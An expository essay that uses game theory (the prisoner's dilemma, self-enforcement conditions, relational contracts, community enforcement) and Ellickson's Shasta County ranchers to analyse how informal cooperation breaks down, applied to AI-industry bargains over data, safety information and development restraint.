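# How informal cooperation breaks down when one party's incentives change, with cases from the AI industry

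## What a tacit bargain is, and the three AI bargains examined here

A tacit bargain is an exchange that each side keeps up without an enforceable contract, expecting the other to do the same. Neighbours, trading partners, rival companies and governments all have them. Sociologists, lawyers, economists and game theorists have asked why such arrangements last, and why some break down when one side's gains, losses or prospects change.

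The way neighbours handled stray cattle in the foothills of Shasta County, in northern California, is a good example of a tacit bargain. The law professor Robert Ellickson (1986) described it in *Of Coase and Cattle*. When cattle got through a fence and ate a neighbour's grass, the landowner telephoned the animal's owner, who came to fetch it, apologised and said thank you. If the stray was hard to separate from the herd, a rancher might feed it for weeks or months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100, and ask for nothing. In most years nobody in the county filed a lawsuit over trespassing livestock.

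Good manners only partly explain this. Most residents expected to be on both ends of such incidents sooner or later, so small losses roughly evened out. They also dealt with one another over water, fence repairs, controlled burns and the volunteer fire department, and kept a rough mental account of it all. One man, whom Ellickson calls Larry Brennan, lost six or seven tons of hay to the cattle of a large rancher, Frank Ellis. He turned down Ellis's offer to replace it, partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt. Residents could also penalize offenders, starting with gossip. If that failed, a victim might drive the animals somewhere very inconvenient or threaten to shoot them. Six landowners told Ellickson, without being pressed, that they had made that threat. Residents rarely turned to the law. Ellickson thought this was because it took too much time and money to learn and enforce,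 while neighbours with a long future together could enforce their own rules with little effort.

This general expectation is known as the norm of reciprocity. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner (1960), in *La norma de reciprocidad*, the Spanish version of his essay "The Norm of Reciprocity", proposed that every society shares a norm with at least two parts: people should help those who have helped them, and should not injure them. How much a person owes depends on how badly they needed the help, the giver's resources and the giver's motives. Lodewijkx (2018), in the encyclopedia entry *Reciprocity, Norm of*, credits Gouldner with a further rule, that people may rightly penalise those who fail to reciprocate. Gouldner left it to future research whether retaliation belongs to the same norm or to a separate one. In Shasta County the two went together, and the term reciprocity norm here means a shared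 expectation that people return benefits and respond to breaches.

Gouldner did not think the norm was enough to keep an exchange going. He warned against what he called the Pollyanna fallacy, the cheerful assumption that anyone who receives a benefit will be grateful and repay it. In *On the Norm of Reciprocity*, Hénaff (2010) makes a different objection, that some exchanges bring neither side a material gain. He borrows an example from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss: in cheap restaurants in the south of France, a diner pours his small flask of wine into a stranger's glass, and the stranger does the same for him. Both end up with as much wine as they started with, but they have become acquainted. An account of a bargain's gains and losses has to include such social ties.

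### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists do make the reduction, and their standard tool for it is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, meaning to cheat or to withhold their part. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), four letters stand for what one player can get: T (temptation) for cheating a cooperator, R (reward) when both cooperate, P (punishment) when both defect, and S (sucker) for cooperating with a cheat. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T is greater than R, R greater than P, and P greater than S. A common choice of numbers is T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Let two ranchers play, where cooperating means controlling one's own herd and putting up with the odd stray, and defecting means letting the herd graze next door:

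| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rancher cooperates** | 3 for each | 0 for the rancher, 5 for the neighbour |
| **Rancher defects** | 5 for the rancher, 0 for the neighbour | 1 for each |

If the neighbour cooperates, the rancher gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the neighbour defects, the rancher gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The rancher gets more by defecting either way, and so does the neighbour, so both defect and get 1 when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can do better by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not, because either rancher could go from 3 to 5 by defecting. Taking turns at defecting would also leave them worse off than cooperating, since 5 one season and 0 the next averages 2.5.

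An ordinary swap has the same structure. Suppose two people each own something worth 1 to its owner and 3 to the other person. If they trade, each has 3, and if they don't, each has 1. If one takes without giving, that person has 4 and the other has nothing. Exchange therefore creates this dilemma whenever neither side can compel the other to deliver.

The two parties need not have the same payoffs, and their payoffs need not be measured on a common scale. Each party has its own T, R, P and S, and the dilemma holds as long as each party's values fall in the right order. One party's payoffs can therefore change while the other's stay the same.

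The ranchers can escape the dilemma because they will meet again. In a repeated game, the same players expect to face each other in similar situations many times. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who are usually credited with discovering the dilemma, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950, and Nash pointed out in his comments on their report that a long series is a different game from a single round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a cartel of four firms that restrict output to keep prices high. Each could make more by overproducing for a while, but each knows that the others could then undercut it for long enough to wipe out the gain.

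A rancher who cheats once gets 5 that season, but if the neighbour then stops cooperating for good, the rancher gets 1 in every later season. An honest rancher gets 3 each season. After two seasons both have 6. After three the cheat has 7 and the honest rancher has 9, and the gap grows by 2 each season after that. This calculation values next year's grass as much as this year's, and it assumes that there will be a next year and that the neighbour notices the cheating. A family of results known as the folk theorem shows that when these assumptions hold well enough, cooperation can be an equilibrium, though only one of very many.

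### Four kinds of ending

People say an arrangement like this has collapsed when they stop getting what they used to get. At least four different events fit that description, and they call for different responses.

A party may cheat in secret. Around 1978, a Shasta landowner named Tom Hailey found Curtis McCall's cattle on his land, and McCall acted as if they had wandered in. Hailey later found a salt block there, which ranchers put out to keep a herd in place, and concluded that McCall had trespassed on purpose and lied about it. A secret cheat collects T only while the other side keeps cooperating, so he has a strong reason to keep up the appearance of the bargain. The victim gets S and may blame bad luck.

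In an open withdrawal, one side visibly stops doing its part, and from then on each side gets its outside option, meaning whatever it can have without the bargain. Formulas usually write this payoff as P, the same letter as for mutual defection, which is a simplification. In some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a player can refuse to play and receive a payoff somewhere between P and R, the payoff for mutual cooperation. The best reply to a defector is then to leave rather than stay and defect in return. Neighbours who share a fence may not be able to leave.

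In a renegotiation, a party still wants the exchange but on different terms. Doug Heinz, who owned a small property near Ellis's ranch, had repeated trouble with Ellis's cattle. He seized three that had broken through his fence and boarded them for three months, and when Ellis asked for them back, Heinz wanted payment for the pasture. Ranchers in the county fed each other's strays for free, so this was a new price. Ellis told him "You know I'm good for it", got his cattle back, and refused to pay the bill. Heinz sued for $750 in January 1981. Eight days later Ellis sued him for $11,500, alleging among other things that Heinz had shot two of his cows, which Heinz denied. By then the dispute was clearly an open break. It ended that December with a $400 settlement, which Ellis's insurer paid.

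A bargain can also fade because one side no longer needs it. Gouldner argued that whether one party keeps supplying another depends on what it gets back, how much power the other has over it, and what alternatives each has. A rancher who sells his herd has no strays for anyone to tolerate, so his neighbours' patience is worth little to him, and he may become less patient with theirs. His R has fallen or his P has risen, so R is no longer larger than P. He has broken no promise and hidden nothing, but the dilemma is gone because he would be no better off if both sides cooperated than if neither did. Ellickson saw a milder version among ranchers who turned their cattle loose in the mountains each summer. They were less careful about neighbourly rules than other ranchers, perhaps, he suggested, because they had fewer and shorter dealings with the people their cattle bothered.

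Closer watching would have helped Hailey, but it does nothing for a bargain that is fading, because there is no breach to find. Threatening to end the exchange may bring a secret cheat back into line, but it has little effect on someone who would hardly miss the exchange. The two sides can also disagree about which of these is happening. Heinz presumably thought he was asking for fair payment, while a rancher raised on the old custom might already see a bill for pasture as a withdrawal. One kind of ending can also turn into another, as happened with Heinz.

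### The three AI bargains

One bargain concerns access to data. Websites, publishers and volunteers, such as Wikipedia's writers, put material online where anyone's software can collect it, and in return the companies that use it give credit and send visitors. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), who work for the non-profits Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, describe similar terms in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* and argue that the bargain has broken down with the arrival of generative AI. The bargain never specified how much credit or traffic a site would get. Its best-known instrument is robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists which automated visitors may read which pages. Those visitors can ignore the file.

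Another bargain concerns safety information. Frontier developers, the companies training AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, tell one another about weaknesses, threats and worrying abilities they have found, and each expects warnings from the others in return. They do this mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. In testimony in June 2026, its director listed its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026).

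The remaining bargain is about restraint. A developer holds back from building or releasing a stronger model and expects its rivals to do the same. The industry's word in 2026 for deliberately slowing down without stopping is "pacing." Governments are also a party to this bargain. They get early word of new capabilities and time to prepare, and their main concession is letting developers set many of their own limits.

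Calling the second and third of these bargains tacit needs some defence, because both have some written basis. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the member firms signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. But the Forum's own announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, describes the sharing between firms as voluntary, so how much a company discloses still depends largely on what it expects from the others. Dealings with governments are similar. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes a developer voluntarily briefing an agency about a new capability, in an exchange that may be informal and in which the two agree on what is useful to share.

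An AI company may be tempted to take content without sending visitors back. A developer may be tempted to read its rivals' safety warnings while withholding its own findings, or to keep building while the others wait. The bargains differ in what is exchanged. Gouldner distinguished exchanges of unlike things that the parties regard as equal in value from exchanges of like for like. Content for visitors is the first kind, so the two sides can disagree about whether the exchange is equal even if neither has cheated. Creative Commons' *Reciprocity in the Age of AI* (2025) rejects any compulsory one-to-one exchange, arguing that those who benefit from shared knowledge and can give something back should do so in whatever way is appropriate. Exchanges of safety findings or restraint are closer to like for like, which should make fairness easier to judge. But it is hard to see what the other side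 has held back, since a rival that sends no warning may have found nothing or may be withholding what it found.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show how large T may grow, or how short the future may become, before cooperation stops being worthwhile. Checking whether a real case meets those conditions requires knowing the actual payoffs, and in the AI industry most of them are private. Experimenters avoid this problem by setting the payoffs themselves, so they can change one, hold the others constant, and attribute any difference in behaviour to that change. But their subjects are usually volunteers playing for modest sums over a short time, in conditions quite different from those of two companies with billions at stake.

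Records such as export prices or server logs measure how big a change was in a real setting with real stakes, but several things tend to change at once. Case histories show who moved first, what the other side knew at that point, and whether anyone attempted new terms before the break. But someone has chosen which cases to write up, and bargains that hold seldom leave records. Ellickson picked Shasta County because its board had changed the liability rule for stray cattle in one area after another since 1945, which let him look for an effect of the law. However, he did most of his landowner interviews in two places that had recently fought over that rule, and he warned that people there probably knew the law better than most. Cases from the AI industry have a further problem, because the people best placed to describe a breach often work for the company that committed it or the one harmed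 by it.

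## When cooperation between two parties enforces itself

Real parties, unlike the ranchers in those calculations, discount the future, lose partners who move away or go bankrupt, and fail to notice cheating. If we put a number on each of these factors, we can calculate how much one side's incentives can change before a tacit bargain breaks down.

### The self-enforcement condition

The discount factor, δ (delta), is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values next season's payoff relative to this season's. At δ = 0.8, a payoff of 10 is worth 8 if it comes next season and 6.4 if it comes the season after. A low δ may reflect impatience, high interest rates, or a firm's need for cash this quarter to stay open.

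Suppose both ranchers play grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the other side defects and then defecting for good. A rancher who stays honest gets R every season, which adds up to

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A rancher who cheats gets T once. His neighbour then defects for good, his own best reply is to go on defecting, and he gets P in every later season:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

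Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and collecting the δ terms gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

This is the self-enforcement condition, and the fraction is the threshold that a party's δ has to reach. We only need to check whether a party gains by cheating now, because every season is the same while cooperation lasts. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.8, honesty is worth 15 and cheating is worth 9, so the ranchers have a comfortable margin.

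The same condition can be rearranged to set the one-time gain from cheating against the loss that follows:

T − R ≤ δ(R − P) / (1 − δ).

For the ranchers, the gain is 2 and the loss is 8. Neither version includes S, the payoff for being cheated, because the calculation assumes that the other side is about to cooperate. A party that doubts this will care a good deal about S.

### When one party's payoffs change

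Each party has its own T, R, P and δ, and the condition has to hold for each of them separately. A wide margin on one side does not make up for a shortfall on the other. Take two ranchers who both have δ = 0.8, and change only the neighbour's situation:

| Change for the neighbour | Threshold | Effective discount factor | Does cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.80 | Yes |
| T rises from 5 to 12 | 0.82 | 0.80 | No |
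| P rises from 1 to 2.6 | 0.83 | 0.80 | No |
| A 40% chance each season that the relationship ends anyway | 0.50 | 0.48 | No |

With T at 12 the neighbour gets 16 by cheating, and with P at 2.6 he gets 15.4. Honesty is still worth 15.

The bargain fails if T rises from 5 to above 11, P rises from 1 to above 2.5, or R falls from 3 to below 1.8. A cheat collects T once but P in every season afterwards, so at δ = 0.8 an extra unit of T adds 1 to the value of cheating and an extra unit of P adds 4. A fall in R does even more damage. A lasting improvement in what a party could get elsewhere is therefore more dangerous than a one-off temptation of the same size, and it is probably harder for the other side to see.

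The rancher whose own payoffs have not changed would willingly keep cooperating, but if he can work out that his neighbour is about to cheat, he will cheat too, perhaps first. So the party that is seen to end a bargain may not be the one whose incentives changed.

The last row of the table covers h, the chance per season that the relationship ends for reasons other than cheating, such as the neighbour selling up, dying or going bankrupt. Next season's cooperation then arrives only with probability 1 − h, so δ(1 − h) replaces δ in the condition and the threshold stays the same. With δ = 0.8, cooperation in the base game holds as long as h is no higher than 0.375. At that limit, the relationship lasts about 2.7 seasons on average. This substitution assumes that a breakdown leaves both parties at P, the same payoff a cheat ends up with. Cooperation would hold at a higher h if a clean record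 helped an honest rancher find a new partner on better terms than P, but only at a lower h if a breakdown ruined him.

Two changes that would each leave cooperation intact can end it when they occur together. Raising T to 7 raises the threshold to 0.67, which is below a δ of 0.8. An h of 0.2 lowers the effective discount factor to 0.64, which is above the original threshold of 0.5. If both changes affect the same party, its effective discount factor of 0.64 is below the new threshold of 0.67, and the bargain fails.

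### The folk theorem and what it leaves open

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved a general version of the ranchers' argument ("supergame" is an older word for a repeated game). If the players discount the future little enough, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than they would get in some equilibrium of the single round. They keep to that outcome until someone deviates, then play the single-round equilibrium for good. The threat is credible because no player gains by departing from an equilibrium alone.

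Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) showed in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the other can hold them to. If either deviates, each holds the other's payoff down for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the original arrangement. If either shirks during the punishment, the count starts again. With three or more players, the result also requires that the group can reward those who carry out a punishment, and it can fail when everyone's payoffs always rise and fall together.

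In the ranchers' game, a player who always defects never gets less than P, so the harshest punishment one rancher can inflict on the other is a payoff of P forever. If grim trigger cannot keep a party cooperating, nothing else the other party does alone can. Cooperation can also become impossible abruptly as δ falls. In Fudenberg and Maskin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, defection in every round is the only equilibrium when δ is below one half, but at exactly one half cooperation becomes possible, along with many other patterns.

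Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible, but it does not mean that anyone will cooperate. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium at every δ. Lopsided bargains can also be equilibria. Suppose the rancher lets his neighbour's herd onto his land every fourth season, and the two cooperate in the other three. The rancher averages 2.25 and the neighbour 3.5. At δ = 0.8, grim trigger sustains this arrangement, because even in the bad season the rancher loses more by ending the bargain than by keeping to it. The theorem gives no reason to expect equal terms rather than lopsided ones, and it doesn't explain how two parties come to expect the same arrangement.

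Economists often get round this by assuming that the players settle on whichever equilibrium is best for them as a group, but this is an assumption about people rather than a result. Research on AI agents has the same gap. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that agents which learn one another's strategies and plan ahead end up close to some equilibrium of the repeated game, but not which one they reach. So the condition is better at predicting that a bargain will fail than that one will form.

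### A known last round

Now suppose both ranchers know that the neighbour will sell his ranch after the tenth season. Both defect in the tenth season because there is no future cooperation to protect. They also defect in the ninth, because the only available threat is defection in the tenth, which will happen anyway. The same reasoning applies to every earlier season, so they never cooperate. A longer horizon makes no difference if the end date is fixed and known. Cooperation holds with h = 0.2, where the end is uncertain and the relationship lasts five seasons on average, but not in a relationship that both sides know will last exactly fifty seasons.

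In practice people often do cooperate in long games with a known end, as Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledged. One explanation, which David Kreps and others had developed a few years earlier, is that players are not sure about each other. Suppose each rancher thinks there is a small chance that the other will cooperate until someone cheats him, even when cheating first would gain him more. An ordinary rancher then has a reason to behave like that type. With the ranchers' payoffs, a one-in-ten chance and no discounting, Fudenberg and Maskin's bound implies that cooperating is the better choice as long as 25 or more seasons remain, counting the current one. This explanation is limited, though, because Fudenberg and Maskin also showed that a suitable kind of irrationality can support almost any outcome that the infinite game allows.

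### Booms

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) argued in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* that booms make it harder for companies to keep prices high by tacit agreement. In their main model, a firm that cuts its price slightly takes the whole market for one period. With four equal firms, the cheat gains the other three firms' shares of the current profit. The punishment is the loss of future profits, which depends on average future demand. When demand is unusually high today, the gain from cheating grows but the punishment stays the same.

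In the ranchers' game, suppose one good season multiplies that season's payoffs by five. The gain from cheating rises from 2 to 10 while the future loss stays at 8, so the bargain fails for that season. If every later season were also five times better, the loss would be 40 and the bargain would be as secure as before. Cooperation is harder to sustain when present payoffs are high compared with expected future ones. An expected decline should therefore strain cooperation much as a boom does, even before payoffs fall.

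The firms in the model see the boom coming and cut their agreed price just far enough that cheating is no longer profitable, so their cooperation weakens but does not collapse into a price war. Rotemberg and Saloner also looked at firms that can choose only between the monopoly price and open competition. Cooperation between those firms collapses whenever demand is high enough. An agreement that can be scaled down can therefore survive shocks that would end an all-or-nothing one.

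Rotemberg and Saloner rejected the folklore among economists that price wars come in recessions, based on evidence from railroads in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and cement, whose price tended to fall when demand rose. They conceded that one could build a model in which price wars do come in recessions. Their own result depends on treating each period's demand as independent of the last. If a boom today is a sign of more booms to come, the future loss from cheating rises too, and the strain on cooperation is smaller.

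### When the parties cannot see everything

So far a cheat has always been caught. Let q be the detection chance, the chance that the other side notices a breach and traces it to whoever committed it. A cheat now risks the future loss only with probability q, so the condition becomes

T − R ≤ q × δ(R − P) / (1 − δ).

For the ranchers at δ = 0.8, that means 2 ≤ 8q, so cooperation holds as long as q is at least 0.25. If T rises to 8, the gain from cheating becomes 5 and q has to be at least 0.625. Better monitoring can therefore make up for a bigger temptation, but if the gain exceeds 8, even certain detection is not enough.

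The opposite mistake is to punish someone who did nothing wrong. If a rancher under grim trigger wrongly concludes, one season in ten, that his neighbour has cheated, the effect on honest dealing is the same as a 0.1 chance of breakdown each season. The bargain eventually ends even though neither of them broke it.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose firms see the market price but not each other's output, so they cannot tell whether a low price means that a firm overproduced or that customers bought less. The firms agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then go back to restricting output. A firm that overproduces makes more money now but raises the chance of setting off a period of competition, and the agreed output must be set so that these two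 effects balance.

In this equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows this. When the price falls, each firm can be sure that weak demand was the cause, but the firms carry out the punishment anyway. If they excused low prices because they trusted one another, firms could overproduce without risk and would soon start doing so. Firms may also give up some profit in normal times, because a less ambitious agreement needs fewer and shorter punishments.

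Green and Porter argued that price collapses every few years can be part of how a working cartel holds together, though an outsider might take them for repeated failures to form one. In other tacit bargains too, a spell of non-cooperation does not prove that anyone defected or that the arrangement is over. But the arrangement can survive only if the parties have an agreed way back to cooperation. Green and Porter's model also assumes a stable industry whose firms know one another's costs, which is a strong assumption when one party's incentives have just changed.

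### Relational contracts

Economists have applied the same reasoning to business. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) defines relational contracts as informal agreements sustained by the value of future dealings. They are common even alongside detailed formal contracts. The 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers union, for example, had important gaps that informal agreements covered. A court can enforce only terms that the parties can specify in advance and prove afterwards. A relational contract can also depend on things that only the two parties can judge, such as whether a component was good, but it holds only if each side prefers keeping the agreement to breaking it.

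In their model, a supplier uses an asset to make a good, and the customer promises a bonus if the good turns out well. If the customer owns the asset, it can refuse to pay the bonus and still keep the good. If the supplier owns the asset, the customer has to pay at least what the good would fetch elsewhere. The customer's promise may therefore be reliable under one form of ownership but not the other, even when the people are the same and equally patient. Supplier ownership has a drawback, because it gives the supplier a reason to spend effort making the good attractive to other buyers. That improves the supplier's bargaining position without necessarily helping the customer. They also discuss a kind of breach emphasised by the economist Benjamin Klein, in which a shock leads one firm to abandon the informal understanding by insisting on the letter of the written contract.

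Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, found that the best self-enforcing agreement can often keep the same terms in every period. When the paying side cannot observe effort, the best contract has just two levels of pay. Self-enforcement also limits how much either side can promise, so a relationship that isn't worth much can support only weak incentives.

One party may not know the other's outside option, and so may not know how much the other values the relationship. Halac (2012), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, modelled an employer or buyer whose outside option is private. If the employer or buyer has the bargaining power, it wants to understate its outside option, because a partner who thinks it depends on the relationship will believe bigger promises, which it can then break. If the partner has the bargaining power, the employer or buyer wants to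 overstate its outside option to get better terms. A party's own account of how much it needs the relationship is therefore poor evidence of whether the condition for self-enforcement holds.

A better formal contract can make everyone worse off by improving one party's outside option. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, considered a firm that pays staff partly by a formula based on measurable results and partly through an informal promise to reward good work that the formula misses. If the formula is poor, the firm needs its staff's trust and keeps its promise. If the formula becomes nearly perfect, the firm loses little by breaking the promise and relying on the formula. The staff know this, so they don't believe the promise from the start, even where it would have produced the best possible result.

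In the ranchers' example, this hurts both sides. Suppose they could sign a written grazing contract that gives each of them 2.6 a season. That is much better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection, but it raises the threshold to 0.83, so their informal arrangement can no longer hold at δ = 0.8. Both end up with 2.6 instead of 3. The 2001 paper similarly found that, for firms, even a mediocre market alternative may make every better informal arrangement unworkable.

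Formal contracts don't always have this effect. In the 1994 model, more accurate measures sometimes make the whole relationship more valuable, which gives the firm more reason to keep its informal promises. If the written contract also covered part of what the ranchers do together and raised R to 3.6, the threshold would be only 0.58. The outcome depends on whether the improvement benefits the parties more while they cooperate or after they have fallen out.

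### Repairs

If one party's condition fails and the other's holds with room to spare, the second party can pay the first to stay. The payment raises the recipient's R and lowers the payer's. Suppose the rancher gives the neighbour whose T has risen to 12 a payment of 0.2 at the end of every season in which the neighbour kept his part. The neighbour's R becomes 3.2 and his threshold falls to 0.8, exactly what is needed, while the rancher's R drops to 2.8 and his threshold rises only to 0.55. The method works until the neighbour's T reaches 17, when the payment has to be 1.2 and the rancher is also on the point of cheating. If both ranchers had a T of 12, no payment would help, since neither would have room to spare. Because the party whose position changed gets the better terms, the other may well see the payment as extortion.

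A hostage is something valuable that a party loses if it cheats, so it lowers that party's T by the hostage's value. A stake worth 1 would lower the neighbour's T from 12 to 11, again just enough if the stake doesn't reduce his payoff while he cooperates. The holder may be tempted to keep the hostage, which raises the holder's own T. The best hostage therefore matters a great deal to the party giving it and is useless to the party holding it, or is kept by a neutral third party.

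Deposits are a form of hostage that can be built up gradually. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) uses them to deal with a known last round. In each period the players may put money with an intermediary, who returns it at the end to everyone except the first to deviate. Each player's deposits must total at least T − R, the temptation in the final round, however long the game lasts. For the ranchers that is 2, so in a bargain that both know will last three seasons, each could deposit 0.8 after the first season and 1.2 after the second. In the third season, cheating brings 5 and loses the deposit, while cooperating brings 3 plus the returned 2, so cheating gains nothing. With cooperation secure in the last season, the threat of losing it deters cheating in the second, and then in the first. The only cost is having the money tied up for a while.

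Deposits give each side something to lose when a fixed end date removes the prospect of future dealings, but they can't save a bargain that would fail even without an end date. Because nobody has paid anything in at the start, the neighbour with a T of 12 would cheat in the first season unless he had to hand over a stake before the dealing began. The intermediary also has to see what each side did, so deposits deter less when breaches are hard to detect and q is low.

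Linking several dealings, so that cheating in one ends them all, raises both the gain from cheating and the loss that follows, because a cheat would then cheat in all of them at once. Linking two identical dealings doesn't help, since the gain and the loss both double. Linking helps when the loss from cheating in one dealing exceeds the gain by enough to cover the shortfall in another. With a T of 12 in the grazing bargain, the neighbour gains 9 by cheating and loses 8. If he also shares fence repairs with the rancher on the original payoffs, cheating there gains him 2 and loses him 8. When the two are linked, he gains 11 by cheating and loses 16, so both bargains hold. The Shasta County ranchers' many other dealings with one another may have protected their custom on strays in this way. But if T in the grazing bargain rose to 20, the total gain would be 19, and the link would end the fence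 repairs too, though they would have survived alone. When other people also refuse to deal with a cheat, his P falls as well, even if the two original parties have not linked any dealings.

Softer punishments make cheating more attractive because a cheat can expect more after a breach, so they work only when a bargain has some margin. The ranchers' bargain has plenty. A cheat would lose 2 × (0.8 + 0.64) = 2.88 from two seasons of mutual defection followed by a return to normal, more than the 2 he gains. A single season would be too short, since he would lose only 1.6. A false alarm does less harm if it leads to two seasons of defection than if it leads to a permanent break. The two-season threat is also easier to believe, because after a permanent break both ranchers would be better off agreeing to start again, and a cheat who expects that has little to fear.

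Salizzoni and colleagues quantify a drawback of leniency in groups. In their example, eight players pay into a common pot, and after one stops paying, some of the others keep contributing instead of all stopping. The group loses less that way, but the defector still benefits from the others' payments, so each player needs a larger deposit at stake to stay honest.

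## When a community can punish a defector

Two ranchers can keep each other honest because each expects to need the other again. A merchant at a distant fair or a buyer on eBay may never deal with the same partner twice, so they may have no chance to retaliate if cheated. Other people may punish the cheater instead, which game theorists call community enforcement. It depends on what those people know and what they lose by refusing to deal with the cheater.

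### Contagion

Punishing a defector is hardest in a group whose members meet at random, cannot recognise one another, and know only what has happened to them personally. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that cooperation can survive even there. Everyone starts by cooperating, and anyone who meets a defector defects against everybody from then on. A single act of cheating therefore spreads defection through the group until it reaches people the first cheat will meet later.

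Suppose four ranchers pair off at random each season, with the same payoffs as before and a discount factor of 0.8. One of them, Ann, cheats Bill and gets 5. Next season she has a one-in-three chance of meeting Bill again, in which case they both defect and she gets 1. Otherwise she cheats a third rancher for another 5 while Bill cheats the fourth, and after that all four defect for good. Cheating is worth about 11.9 to Ann and honesty is worth 15, so the threat deters her. The threat is weaker than with a fixed partner, where cheating was worth only 9, because Ann may get to cheat someone else before all four are defecting. Deterring cheating among the four takes a discount factor of at least 0.69, compared with 0.5 for two fixed partners.

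The number of defectors can at most double each round, so defection takes at least ten rounds to spread to a thousand people and at least twenty to spread to a million. In the survey *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) calls the requirement this places on patience quite permissive, because the delay grows much more slowly than the group. How often people deal with each other still matters. At a discount factor of 0.8 per round, a loss ten rounds away counts for about a tenth of its size. At 0.99, which might suit people who trade every day, it counts for about nine tenths.

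Contagion can start with a mistake. If one of the four ranchers takes a wandering cow for a deliberate trespass and defects, the defection spreads through the group just as if someone had cheated, and all four go from 3 a season to 1. A bigger group is more likely to have someone make a mistake. If each member slips once in a thousand rounds, the chance of a slip in any round is 0.4% in a group of four and 63% in a group of a thousand.

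A patient victim may also prefer to keep cooperating rather than spread the defection, because this slows the collapse. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, found a way around both problems. In one version, members now and then restart cooperation together when they see a public random signal, which makes the punishment just long enough to deter the first defection. At that level of punishment, someone who has just met a defector prefers to defect too, because a player gains more from defecting when more people are already doing it. Rare mistakes do the group little harm because cooperation eventually restarts.

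That answer works for a group of fixed size as mistakes become very rare. Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya studied a different disturbance, in which a small but fixed share of members always cheat. In a large enough anonymous group, this almost wipes out cooperation, however patient the others are. An ordinary member who also starts cheating all the time loses almost nothing, because the group behaves much as if it had contained one more habitual cheat from the start. Recognising one another does not help much if any two members seldom meet. Gossip helps more, because a partner who passes on an opinion of everyone else conveys more information as the group grows.

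### Labels and record-keepers

A group that knows who cheated can boycott that person and keep dealing with everyone else. The simplest way to share this information is to attach a label to each member, such as a seller's rating. But if the label records only what a member did, someone who punishes a cheat can be marked as a cheat too.

The ranchers' payoffs show why. A rancher gets 5 by cheating an honest stranger and 3 by cooperating, so he will cooperate only if a clean record is worth at least 2 to him. Cooperating with a known cheat leaves him 1 worse off than defecting, so he will defect only if a clean record is worth at most 1. No value meets both conditions. A label that also reflects what the other side did avoids the problem, because the group can then excuse a defection against a cheat. A right to refuse a deal also avoids it. Nobody is tempted to walk away from a partner he expects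 to be honest, so the group doesn't need to ask why a member walked away.

Someone has to keep these records, and others have to consult them. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled the private judges who settled disputes among medieval merchants, with the Champagne fairs of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries in mind. In their model, no two merchants meet twice. Before a deal, a merchant can pay the judge to find out whether his partner has any unpaid judgments. If the partner then cheats him, he can complain, at a further cost, but only if he paid for the search. The judge can award damages but cannot collect them. He can only record who has not paid, and merchants who check refuse to trade honestly with anyone on the list.

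The damages have to be high enough to wipe out the gain from cheating and make complaining worthwhile, but low enough that the cheat would rather pay than lose his future trade. In one example, an honest deal is worth 1, cheating brings 7, a search costs a third of a deal's profit, a complaint costs 3, and half of any payment is lost in the transfer. The cheat gives up 6, which is all of his extra gain, and the victim receives 3, which just covers the complaint. At a discount factor of 0.9, the cheat's future trade after search fees is worth 9 × ⅔, or 6, so he is just willing to pay. This is an extreme case, since every condition is only just met, but the system holds.

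Tying complaints to searches gives traders a reason to check a stranger's record. The check mostly protects other merchants, so a selfish trader would otherwise skip it, but under this rule a trader who skips it can't complain if he is cheated. Since nobody cheats when the system works, the only running cost is the searches.

### The boycott test

These mechanisms differ in how the news gets around, but a single inequality covers the boycott that follows. Suppose a breach brings a member a one-time gain of g. With probability q, other members learn of it and trace it to him. From the next year on, a share s of them then refuse to deal with him for good. Dealing with the whole group is worth v a year to him, over and above what he could get outside it, and we can assume that each member accounts for an equal part of that. The boycott therefore costs him s × v every year. With that in place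 of R − P in the two-party condition, and g in place of T − R, the threat deters him if

g ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × q × s × v.

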